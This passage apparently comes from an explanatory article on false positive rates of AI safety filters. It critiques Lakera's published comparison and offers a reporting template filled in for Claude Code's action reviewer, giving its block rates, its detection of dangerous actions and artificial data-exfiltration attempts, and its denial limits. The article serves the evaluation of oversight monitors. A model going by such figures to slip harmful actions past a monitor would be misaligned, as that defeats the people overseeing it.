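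The 2025 announcement compares Lakera's 0.1–0.2% with about 20% for traditional tools that scan source code for vulnerabilities and 1–5% for cloud security alerts, but doesn't give the denominators. False positive figures for code scanners often mean the share of findings that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. If Lakera's filter had an FPR of 0.2% and caught 90% of attacks, and one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 69% of its flags would be wrong, so it would look worse than the code scanners by that measure.

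A buyer can still test the "below 0.5%" claim on its own tool calls. Lakera recommends running the product in Detect mode first and reviewing what it flags. If about 600 harmless calls produced no flags, that would be reasonable evidence that the buyer's rate is below 0.5%, provided the calls are independent and typical of the buyer's work. The buyer would also need to test harmful calls at the same settings to check that the product catches enough of them.

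### A template for reporting a rate

A published false positive rate needs only a few additional facts to be comparable with others. The table lists them and shows how many Anthropic included when it published the 0.4%. A company that hasn't measured one of them can write "not measured", which is more useful to readers than leaving it out.

| What to report | Claude Code's reviewer |
|---|---|
| System, version and threshold | Two-stage reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default instructions presumably |
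| Unit | One tool call |
| Number of harmless units and wrong blocks | 10,000 tool calls and an FPR of 0.4%, so about 40 wrong blocks |
| Share of actions that skip review, and whether the FPR counts them | Not stated |
| Source of harmless cases | Anthropic employees' real use of Claude Code |
| Who decided that a block was wrong, and by what rule | Not stated |
| Detection rate at the same settings, with the number and source of harmful cases | 83% of 52 real dangerous actions and 94.3% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out |
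| Harmful share of actions in real use | Not stated |
| What happens after a block | The agent receives a reason and can try another way, but stops after three denials in a row or 20 in total |
| Average time lost per wrong block | Described as a single retry, with no time given |
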